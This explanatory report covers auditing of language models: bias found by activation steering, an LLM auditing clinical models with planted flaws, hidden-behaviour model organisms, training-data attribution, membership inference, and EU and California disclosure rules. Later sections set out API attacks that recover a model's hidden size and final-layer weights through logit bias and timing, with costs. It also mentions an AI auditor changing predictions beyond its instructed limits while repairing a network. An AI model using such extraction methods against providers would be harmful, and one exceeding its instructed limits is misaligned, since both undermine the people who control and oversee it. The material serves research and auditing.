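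### Bias that a simple test missed

An experiment on lending is a clearer example of a model's internals revealing something that its outputs had not. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) asked four open-weight models to judge whether loan applicants were good or bad credit risks. They used 1,000 real applicant profiles and tested for gender bias in several ways.

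The standard black-box test changes the applicant's stated gender and compares the answers. For the internal test, the researchers removed the stated gender from the prompt and steered the model's activations from masculine to feminine in small steps. They fitted a straight line to the model's answers and used its slope as the bias score. For Llama 3.1, the standard test found a difference of less than one percentage point, but steering gave a score of about five.

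Such a gap could mean either that the model is biased or that steering pushed it into an unrealistic state. To find out which, the researchers ran another black-box test that replaced the applicants' stated gender with first names. The last column of the table uses only names given almost entirely to one sex in American birth records. A negative number means that the model was less likely to rate women than men as bad credit risks.

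| Model | Steering | Changing the stated gender | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.4 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.2 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −3.7 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

The names revealed most of the bias that steering had suggested in Llama 3.1, and in each of the four models both methods showed bias in the same direction. The sizes of the bias they found are only roughly comparable, because the steering score depends on how the researchers scale the steering vector.

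The result supports both sides of the argument. The internal test revealed a problem that the usual black-box test had missed, and nobody had to think of using names to find it. But an auditor without access to the weights could have found the same problem by using names from the start. Steering may still be better at isolating gender, because names carry other information too. In these tests, steering changed the influence of other factors, such as credit history, by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while using names changed it by up to 0.07.

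Steering gave less certain results when Cyberey and colleagues asked models to convict or acquit imaginary defendants. For Saul-7B, a model built for legal texts, moving the activations from "white" towards "black" gave a bias score of 19.7 for convictions. A second steering vector, made from different texts, gave 4.6. The black-box results varied even more. Changing the defendant's dialect made convictions 2.9 points more common for speakers of African American Language, but stating the defendant's race made them 14.7 points less common for black defendants. An auditor who ran only one of these tests could have reported a bias in either direction, depending on which one.

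### Planted flaws in clinical models

Hospitals use much simpler models to predict how patients will do, and some hospitals can only query them through an interface. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find errors in such models without seeing inside them. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made three flawed copies of each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients. Others treated a known risk factor as protective or predicted a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

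The flaws were large. A typical one lowered a patient's log-odds of a bad outcome by 1, which turns a 50% risk into 27%. Astra was not told which models had flaws. It could write code to run the model on any patient data and see the predictions. It audited each model three times.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models and listed it first in 68. A short program that the researchers wrote for these three kinds of flaw found all 24 planted flaws. The program had an advantage because the researchers knew what to look for, but Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw.

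False alarms were a bigger difficulty. Of the 1,089 reported problems the researchers could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of these were real features of the model but too small to pass, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model at all. Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models with no planted flaw. A hospital could not use Astra to declare a model sound, though it could check each report with further queries.

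Liu and Yang tested the value of access to a model's weights only on two neural networks without planted flaws. They asked Astra to write a formula that reproduced each network's predictions. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation when Astra had the weights and 94.7% when it did not. This suggests that the weights added little to the description, but the test cannot show whether they help to find flaws.

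The same researchers had made a better comparison in *Computation, not weight access* (2026), using networks they had trained on simulated patients with brain haemorrhages. They had removed many deaths of women farmers over 65 from one network's training data, so it underestimated that group's risk of death. Astra identified the group in all three audits with the weights and in all three without them. It also found planted relationships in networks of up to 38,401 weights equally well with and without access to the weights.

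Being able to run calculations mattered much more than having the weights. When Astra had to read the weights as text, without a calculator, it did well on networks of 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. Astra needed the weights only to repair a network, which it did less well than finding the problem. With a calculator, it corrected most of the error for the women farmers but also changed the predictions for other patients by more than the instructions allowed.

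We can infer little about language models from these results. A network with 20 or 25 medical inputs computes a fairly simple function, and an auditor can cover much of it with a few thousand queries. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Astra also received exact log-odds for every patient, which is more than a text-only API returns. A hospital whose supplier returned only "high risk" or "low risk" would need many more queries to find the same flaws.

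### Would frontier models give the same result?

Planted flaws let researchers check an auditor's answer, but the way they plant a flaw can make internal tools look better than they are. Narrow training tends to leave obvious traces in the activations. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models on little except that task, and internal methods found the word unrealistically well. When they later added at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, the methods became much less effective.

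Careless training can also make internal tools look worse. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models from *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether internal tools help an agent that has seen ten examples predict a model's decisions. The original training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation and made their reasoning text look unnatural. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models to follow the same hidden rules with less damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

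Similarly, among 19 models from another collection, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). This does not prove that the damage caused the poor results, since different training methods may also store the behaviour differently. But a tool's failure on a damaged model is weak evidence that it would fail on a healthy one.

Unlike planted flaws, a frontier model's flaws can emerge over a long training process that nobody designed to produce them. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that these flaws may be spread more widely through the network, which could make them harder to find with internal tools. But a more capable model might also be better at hiding a flaw from black-box tests, which would make internal access more useful. There is little evidence on which effect matters more.

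An auditor of a frontier model would also not know whether there was anything to find. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the agent never had to decide that a model had none, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Astra's many reports of faults in sound clinical models suggest that false alarms could be a serious problem with either kind of access.

AuditBench and the study of secret knowledge also tested only some of the uses that Casper and colleagues describe. Neither study let the auditor fine-tune the model or use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures. Their results are good evidence against assuming that current interpretability tools will beat careful questioning, but they do not show that full white-box access would not help an auditor find more. Testing that on a closed frontier model would require its provider to supply the weights or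 equivalent access, as well as the sampling controls that the best black-box tools need.

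## What cannot be known without the training data?

White-box access lets an auditor study everything a network computes, but its training remains opaque because the weights don't record which texts shaped them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* concludes that open weights are only sometimes enough for research on a model's mechanisms, which may also require the training data or code.

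### Questions that the weights leave open

When a model solves a hard problem, it may have worked out the answer or seen it during training. The Allen Institute's OLMo correctly answered a problem from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and its solution included a line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. That line appears word for word in OLMo's training data. The match doesn't prove that OLMo copied it, because any model that can do the arithmetic might write the same line. Someone with the training data can also search for the whole problem, but neither search is possible with only the model's weights.

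Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, makes test scores misleading. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions, but it trained on 10% of the questions in a test and gets all of those right. Its score is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 60% = 64%. A rival that has seen none of the test and can answer 62% of new questions scores 62%, so it ranks lower even though it is better at new questions. A provider could check for contamination by searching its training data for the test questions, but Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed the overlap.

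*FiMMIA* (2025) notes that researchers have responded with tests whose questions change regularly. These tests work only if the questions are newer than the training data. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model's training data includes material from as late as August 2026, so a test published that spring could be in it. OpenAI may also train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, so a researcher who typed test questions into ChatGPT could have added them to the next model's training data.

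The source of a bias is equally hard to find. The lending experiment with steering revealed gender bias in several open-weight models, but it could not show whether the bias came from web pages, from the people who rated answers during fine-tuning, or from text written by an older model. Developers need to know the source to remove the cause, because deleting web pages won't help much if the bias came from the raters.

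Not knowing what a model was trained on can also weaken a lawsuit. A press publisher, Like Company, is suing Google in Hungary over Gemini's use of its articles, and the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how copyright law applies. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the court that the questions about training were hypothetical and inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on the articles. The questions about Gemini's answers were admissible, because the chatbot had presumably used the articles to write them. The publisher could see those answers but not the training data. The opinion, which does not bind the court, discussed the law on training anyway.

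### Influence functions

The most direct way to learn whether a text caused an answer is to train the model again without that text and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every text would take one complete training run per text. Influence functions estimate the result instead. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

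- z is a training text, and z′ is the output that someone wants to explain.
- θ* is the complete list of the model's final weights.
- L is the loss.
- ∇L(θ*, z) is the gradient of the loss for the training text, a list with one number for each weight. ∇L(θ*, z′) is the same list for the output.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each entry in the gradient of the average training loss changes as each weight changes. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a text's pull on the weights into an estimate of how far they would move without it.
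- The raised T means that the final step multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

A positive score means the loss on the output would rise without the training text, so the text helped the model produce that output. Dividing the score by the number of training texts gives the estimated size of the rise.

A model with a single weight w illustrates the calculation. Suppose w is the model's guess at a number, the loss for a number y is ½(w − y)², and the training data are 100 numbers with an average of 3, so training sets w to 3. To estimate how much a training example of 13 helped the model predict a 5, we need the gradients of the loss at 13 and at 5, which are 3 − 13 = −10 and 3 − 5 = −2. H is 1, so the score is 20, and the estimated rise in the loss on the 5 from removing the 13 is 20/100 = 0.20. Training again without the 13 moves w to about 2.90 and raises that loss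 by 0.207, close to the estimate.

For a language model, the same calculation requires both the weights and the training data to compute a gradient for each training text. It also requires the Hessian, a table with N² entries for a model with N weights. For GPT-3, the table would have about 3 × 10²² entries, making it far too large to store or invert.

Researchers therefore use approximations. GradSim ignores the Hessian and compares the gradients directly, TrackStar estimates the Hessian from correlations among gradients, and K-FAC replaces it with much smaller tables for each layer. In Sindlinger's tests, all three also compressed the gradients.

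The formula has other weaknesses. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. It also estimates the effect of each text separately. If 1,000 pages give Paris as the capital of France, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though together they taught the model the fact. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

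Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the methods find the right texts. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or linked the two parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They kept the cases that only the full model got right, since these suggest that the removed sentences mattered. They then counted how many of the ten texts that the methods ranked as most influential were among the removed sentences.

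For sentences like "There are few cars", 86% of the best method's top ten results came from the removed group. The figure was only 30% for sentences like "The boy hurt himself" and at most 35% for facts. An ordinary keyword search found the "himself" sentences every time, but it did worse than the best influence method on facts.

Many of the remaining texts were still relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn how to use "hurt himself". Others were harder to interpret. For a model trained on Wikipedia, K-FAC's top ten often included fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because the researchers scaled the scores in a way that favours very short texts.

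The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its data supported well. The model trained without the relevant sentences still got about 400 of these right. The filter may have missed some sentences, but this model could also have guessed a common answer or generalised from related facts. Even researchers who control all the data can therefore find it hard to separate recall from inference.

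There is better evidence that high scores are meaningful on average. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Sindlinger et al., 2026) tested 15 grammatical patterns and found that removing the most influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Checking this by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even with small models.

Developers can thus use influence scores to choose which training examples to inspect, but the scores are a weak basis for paying an author or blaming a source. Sindlinger and colleagues warn about both uses. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim.

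### Searching for matching text

Searching the training data for the words of an answer takes much less computation. The Allen Institute offers a tool called OLMoTrace that does this for its fully open models (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). The software first sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. It can then find a phrase the way a person finds a word in a dictionary, by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. About 42 halvings are enough to search 4.6 trillion tokens.

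When OLMo writes an answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of text in it that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the answer. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found ten documents with the same words. OLMo would probably still have produced this fact if any one of them had been missing from its training data. It might also have learned the fact from pages that worded it differently, which an exact search doesn't find. Only retraining without the documents could test whether they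 affected the answer.

A missing match doesn't prove that the source is absent from the training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with changed variable names. The new names broke the match into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source of a longer passage no longer ranked first.

### Membership inference

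People who can't search the training data can still use membership inference to try to determine, from a model's behaviour, whether it trained on a particular text. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text and classifies the text as training data if the loss is low. But clichés and simple prose also tend to have low loss, whether or not the model trained on them.

Stronger tests correct for this with reference models. A researcher trains many models, some with the text and some without it, and records each one's loss on the text. If the model under investigation has a loss of ℓ, the researcher computes

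Λ = p(ℓ | trained with the text) / p(ℓ | trained without the text)

A value well above 1 suggests that the model trained on the text. Researchers often summarise a test's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that the test scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside that data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Several early studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 with simple tests, but their comparison texts were unsuitable. To be sure that the model had not seen these texts, the studies used ones written after its training data ended. WikiMIA, a popular collection, compared older Wikipedia passages with passages from after the cut-off in 2023, which a test could separate using recent names and events. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) repeated the test with older passages that had been held out of training. The test still separated them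 from the newer ones, so it was detecting when a text was written rather than whether the model had trained on it.

*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) found similar flaws in six collections of books, papers and other texts. A program could often tell the two groups apart by checking only which words each text contained, without using the language model.

The simple tests often do little better than guessing when the comparison texts are fair. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. A model is usually trained on each text only once, among a huge number of others, so the text may leave little trace. Texts outside the training data also overlap with texts inside it. For example, a news report might be missing from the data even though most of its sentences appear there in other reports.

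Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, examined whether stronger tests would do better. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, each with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. Under typical training conditions, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model, though it did not fall steadily with size. Repeating the training data made detection easier. Training a model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

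These results are probably the best case for an outsider. Hayes and colleagues knew the design of each model they tested and used 128 reference models. Someone investigating a frontier model would have to guess its design, pay to train many similar models and obtain log-probabilities that the leading APIs no longer return. A negative result from such a weak test would not show that the company hadn't trained on the data in question.

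*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that even a much better test could not prove that a model was trained on a particular text. To use a test as evidence, we need to know how often it gives a positive result for text the model wasn't trained on. Measuring that requires comparable texts that were definitely not in the training data. For an old newspaper article, the closest comparisons are other articles from the same newspaper and period, but the model may have been trained on those too.

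An author can avoid this problem by generating 100 random codes, publishing one with her next article and keeping the rest secret. If a later model gives the published code a higher probability than any of the other 99, that would happen by luck 1 time in 100. This method doesn't work for anything she has already published, and it fails if the developer removes the code or the model doesn't retain it.

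### The EU's public summaries

Laws can require companies to describe their data so that outsiders don't have to infer it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as Maynard explains.

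The largest developers were slow to comply. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any summaries. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the Commission could start enforcing the rule. The table compares OpenAI's later summary for GPT-6 Astra with Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

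| What the template asks for | OpenAI's answer | Google's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | Data from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors" |
| Most relevant domain names | "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", among other categories | "publicly available websites" in the same four sectors |
| Private datasets from other parties | Data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | Educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics |
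| Latest date of data | 6 August 2026 | January 2025, with possible later updates |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed specialised models | The Gemini 3 family, and possibly internal models |

Neither company names any websites in answer to the question about domain names. A list of the top 10% of domains is a key requirement of the template, although MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about that requirement's scope. An author who reads these summaries can't tell whether either company used her website.

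The template requires little detail about quantity. OpenAI ticked the box for "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, a range that includes both 11 trillion and 100 trillion. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting such broad ranges.

The dates in the summaries help researchers choose test questions that a model is unlikely to have seen. OpenAI's list of older models that wrote training text also suggests where some of Astra's errors or biases might have come from, but it doesn't show how to trace any particular one to its source.

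*GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, had found 80 summaries by early December 2026. It gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. Smaller developers of open models did much better, with two models from Pleias earning an A+ on both measures.

AIAL also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none. This count may be too high, because a company can cover several models in one summary. For example, the list includes a Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite model that Google's summary names as part of the Gemini 3 Pro family.

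The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's (2026) *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a summary, how they comply with copyright rules. Breaking the rules can eventually cost a company up to 3% of its annual turnover.

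By early December there was no public report of a fine over a summary. The EU investigations that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face concerned incidents during the summer, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). The EU's AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could matter a great deal because outsiders can rarely tell whether a summary is accurate.

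### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 (Civil Code section 3111), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 to post documentation about their training data, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The law covers twelve categories of information, such as whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. But Parker, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, says it doesn't define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism.

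OpenAI's entire response, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is a few short paragraphs. In it, OpenAI covers all of its systems together and acknowledges using "data that may be protected by copyright". The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many other developers to model their statements on those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's statements to the two governments are also hard to reconcile. It told California that its data collection began in about 2018, but its EU summary gives a collection period for crawled data that begins around March 2013. OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so the earlier date may refer to pages that someone else collected, but a reader can't confirm this from either document.

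xAI challenged the California law in court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. The trade-secret argument is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to comply, a point that *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, attributes to the Institute for Law & AI. If OpenAI's few paragraphs satisfy the law, it is hard to see which secrets xAI would have to give up.

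### What a list of sources hides

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why its makers included it or how anyone could contest the choice. Companies' crawlers, for example, have to prioritise some pages over others, and research suggests that this can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr adds that dataset documentation often presents improvised decisions as a tidy story after the fact.

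OpenAI and Google both say they filtered their data for quality, but neither explains what counted as quality. If two companies started from the same web archive and one discarded most pages written in a particular dialect, their lists of sources would be identical, but their models might treat speakers of that dialect very differently.

Orr's argument is strongest for bias, where the cause may lie in a rule that would not appear in any list of the training data. It is weaker for copyright, because an author who wants to know whether a company used her book could find out from a complete list, without any account of the company's reasoning.

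In December 2025 OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, urged California lawmakers not to require developers to give authors even this answer, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025). Gray pointed to the company's growing cooperation with copyright holders, such as its contract with The Associated Press, though such a contract does little for authors who don't have one. He also suggested that lawmakers focus on particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes.

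There are better arguments against publishing the data itself. OpenAI acknowledges that its data may include personal information, which publication would expose. Liu and colleagues admit that OLMoTrace makes copyrighted, personal and toxic material in training data easier to find. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that people who know which data produce a behaviour could manipulate them or demand harmful removals. The exact mixture of sources may also be a real trade secret, since it can affect how well a model performs.

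None of these is a strong reason to refuse a search for one author's work. OLMoTrace can run on any model whose provider has the complete training data, so a company could search its own data privately and tell the author only whether it found her text. She would still have to trust the company to search all of it, unless a regulator or outside auditor could check.

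## What can outsiders infer from a closed model's outputs?

A model's answers carry some information about the network that produced them, even when the provider keeps the weights secret. Outsiders have used these answers to work out how large a model is, check whether a service runs the model it names, and identify fragments of training data. Nobody has yet used them to work out how a model computed a particular answer.

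### How outputs reveal a model's size

At the end of its computation, a language model has a list of activations h. It multiplies this list by a table of weights W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W × h

The number of entries in h is the model's hidden size, which roughly indicates the size of the whole network. The hidden size is much smaller than the vocabulary. GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden sizes of Meta's first Llama models ranged from 4,096 to 8,192.

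Suppose a model has only three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and a hidden size of two. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the activations (a, b) produce the scores a, b and a + b.

| Prompt | Activations (secret) | Scores for "yes", "no" and "maybe" |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) |
| Second | (0, 3) | (0, 3, 3) |
| Third | (4, 5) | (4, 5, 9) |

An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that the third list is twice the first plus the second. Every later list will also be a combination of the first two, because two activations can vary in only two independent ways. The number of independent lists, called the rank, is two here, the same as the hidden size. If the third list had been (4, 5, 7), it would not be a combination of the first two, so the hidden size would have to be at least three.

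*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same reasoning works at full scale. For an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the rank rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048 and then stopped. Because of rounding errors, real lists are never exact combinations of one another, so the researchers looked for the point where each new direction suddenly became tiny. This method gave the hidden size to within one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

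Outsiders can also recover W itself from the lists, up to an unknown transformation. In the toy model, doubling every entry of W and halving every activation would leave the scores unchanged, so outsiders cannot tell from the scores which version the company uses.

### What researchers recovered in 2024

Commercial APIs did not return a score for every token. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let customers add a number to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues used this setting to push other tokens into the top five, a few at a time, and then subtracted the bias to recover the original differences between scores.

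With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

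OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same method at about the same time, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 lists from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo and put the cost at under $1,000. Their raw estimate of the hidden size was between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true number was 4,096, since corrupted outputs would raise the estimate and developers often choose powers of two. The second reason is weak, because OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536, which is not a power of two. They also suggested that the model used about 7 billion weights per token, based on their guess of 4,096 and the typical proportions of other models.

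Neither team recovered any weights beyond the last layer. In the 65-billion-weight Llama model, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 8,192, that layer holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because they include nonlinear steps, where the method's simple algebra no longer works. The method also reveals nothing about the training data.

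### How providers responded

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. The researchers had suggested several defences, such as refusing requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, or adding noise to the scores. A company could also add fake dimensions to the last layer. In one test, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024 instead of 768, so a provider could use it to mislead outsiders about its model's size.

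Accounts differ on what remained available. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reported that OpenAI's API still let users find the log-probability of any token through logit bias. By July 2026, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that most commercial providers had removed logit bias and returned only the log-probability of the generated token. Both may be right, since support varies between models and over time. GPT-6 Astra now returns no log-probabilities.

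These restrictions protect a fairly modest secret, and removing logit bias also stops customers from using it to block unwanted words. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers should treat the leak as a feature, because it lets customers notice when a model changes without letting competitors copy the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list the discovery of a model's hidden size among the risks of giving vetted evaluators grey-box access, though they think legal agreements and controlled interfaces can probably reduce such risks.

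### Estimating size under the new restrictions

An API that hides log-probabilities can still leak information about its model if it offers logit bias. In October 2026, Chen and Gong reported in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that they had recovered the last layer of a small model, up to a transformation, by observing only which tokens the model returned.

Ellis and colleagues did without logit bias but still needed the log-probability of each chosen token. They sent strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji and Braille, that made the model's next token very unpredictable. By sampling each prompt up to a million times, they collected log-probabilities for the same set of tokens across many prompts and could then estimate the rank. They also measured how long the model took to start answering. For long prompts, this time grows roughly in proportion to

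number of layers × hidden size × (prompt length)²

so an estimate of the hidden size leads to an estimate of the number of layers, and then of the total number of weights.

On 32 open models, the attack's estimate of hidden size was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. Even with the correct hidden size, its estimates of depth and total number of weights were off by about half for models with more than 3 billion weights. The attack needed between 100 billion and a trillion tokens per model. The median, about 400 billion tokens, would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. The attack would fail on models such as GPT-6 Astra, because timing alone gives only the product of depth and hidden size.

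A cheaper approach uses only the model's text output. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated the size of closed models from how many questions about obscure facts they answered correctly. A model can calculate a sum, but it has to store the year a minor museum opened, and experiments suggest that networks can store only about two to four bits of such knowledge per weight. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open-weight models of known size. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights, which accounted for 91% of the variation.

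When Li predicted each open model's size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% prediction interval extends about a factor of three in each direction, so for an estimate of 1 trillion weights it runs from about 330 billion to 3 trillion. A model that often refuses questions will look smaller than it is. Li's estimates suggest that several closed models may be larger than the largest open-weight model in the study, which had 1.6 trillion weights, but they cannot establish any single model's size.

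Estimates like these slightly strengthen Google's argument for hiding its training compute, because an outsider who knew the compute and the model's rough size could estimate how many tokens it trained on. That estimate would be poor for a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, because the calculation needs the number of weights used per token and Li's method estimates the total.

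### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama. A company could save money by secretly running a compressed version or a cheaper model. A customer can download the real weights and compare their answers with the company's, but can't expect them to match word for word. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, even with sampling set to always pick the most likely token, because of small differences in hardware and software.

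A two-sample test avoids this problem by asking whether two collections of answers could plausibly come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the sources is

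average similarity within source A + average similarity within source B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Suppose two answers from the real model agree at 40% of positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 50%, and one answer from each agree at 30%. The distance between the two sources is 0.40 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.30. If both ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To check whether 0.30 could be due to chance, the customer can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups a thousand times, and compute the distance for each split. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a distance of 0.30 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

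In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model. It was much less likely to detect a model whose only change was storing each weight with 16 bits instead of 32. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per test. Eleven services, including all of Perplexity's, differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of Together AI's services passed, and the paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded that company. The team published its code.

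A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why. The company may have compressed the model, added a system prompt, made a programming error or used a different model.

A company can also pass a test without serving the model it claims to, especially if it is trying to avoid detection. Cai and colleagues found that trained text classifiers could not tell compressed models from the originals and were right only about 50% of the time. Gao's test did no better than chance when a service sent only 20% of requests to the compressed model. A service could also recognise well-known test questions and use the real model for those.

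The newest work, *API-TAIL* (2026) from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to detect occasional substitution without accusing honest companies. Honest services use different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties, which tend to make all of a service's answers slightly more or less probable under the real model. But a substitute model produces some answers that remain very improbable whatever the temperature. The auditor therefore runs the real model, finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers, and counts those that are still very improbable.

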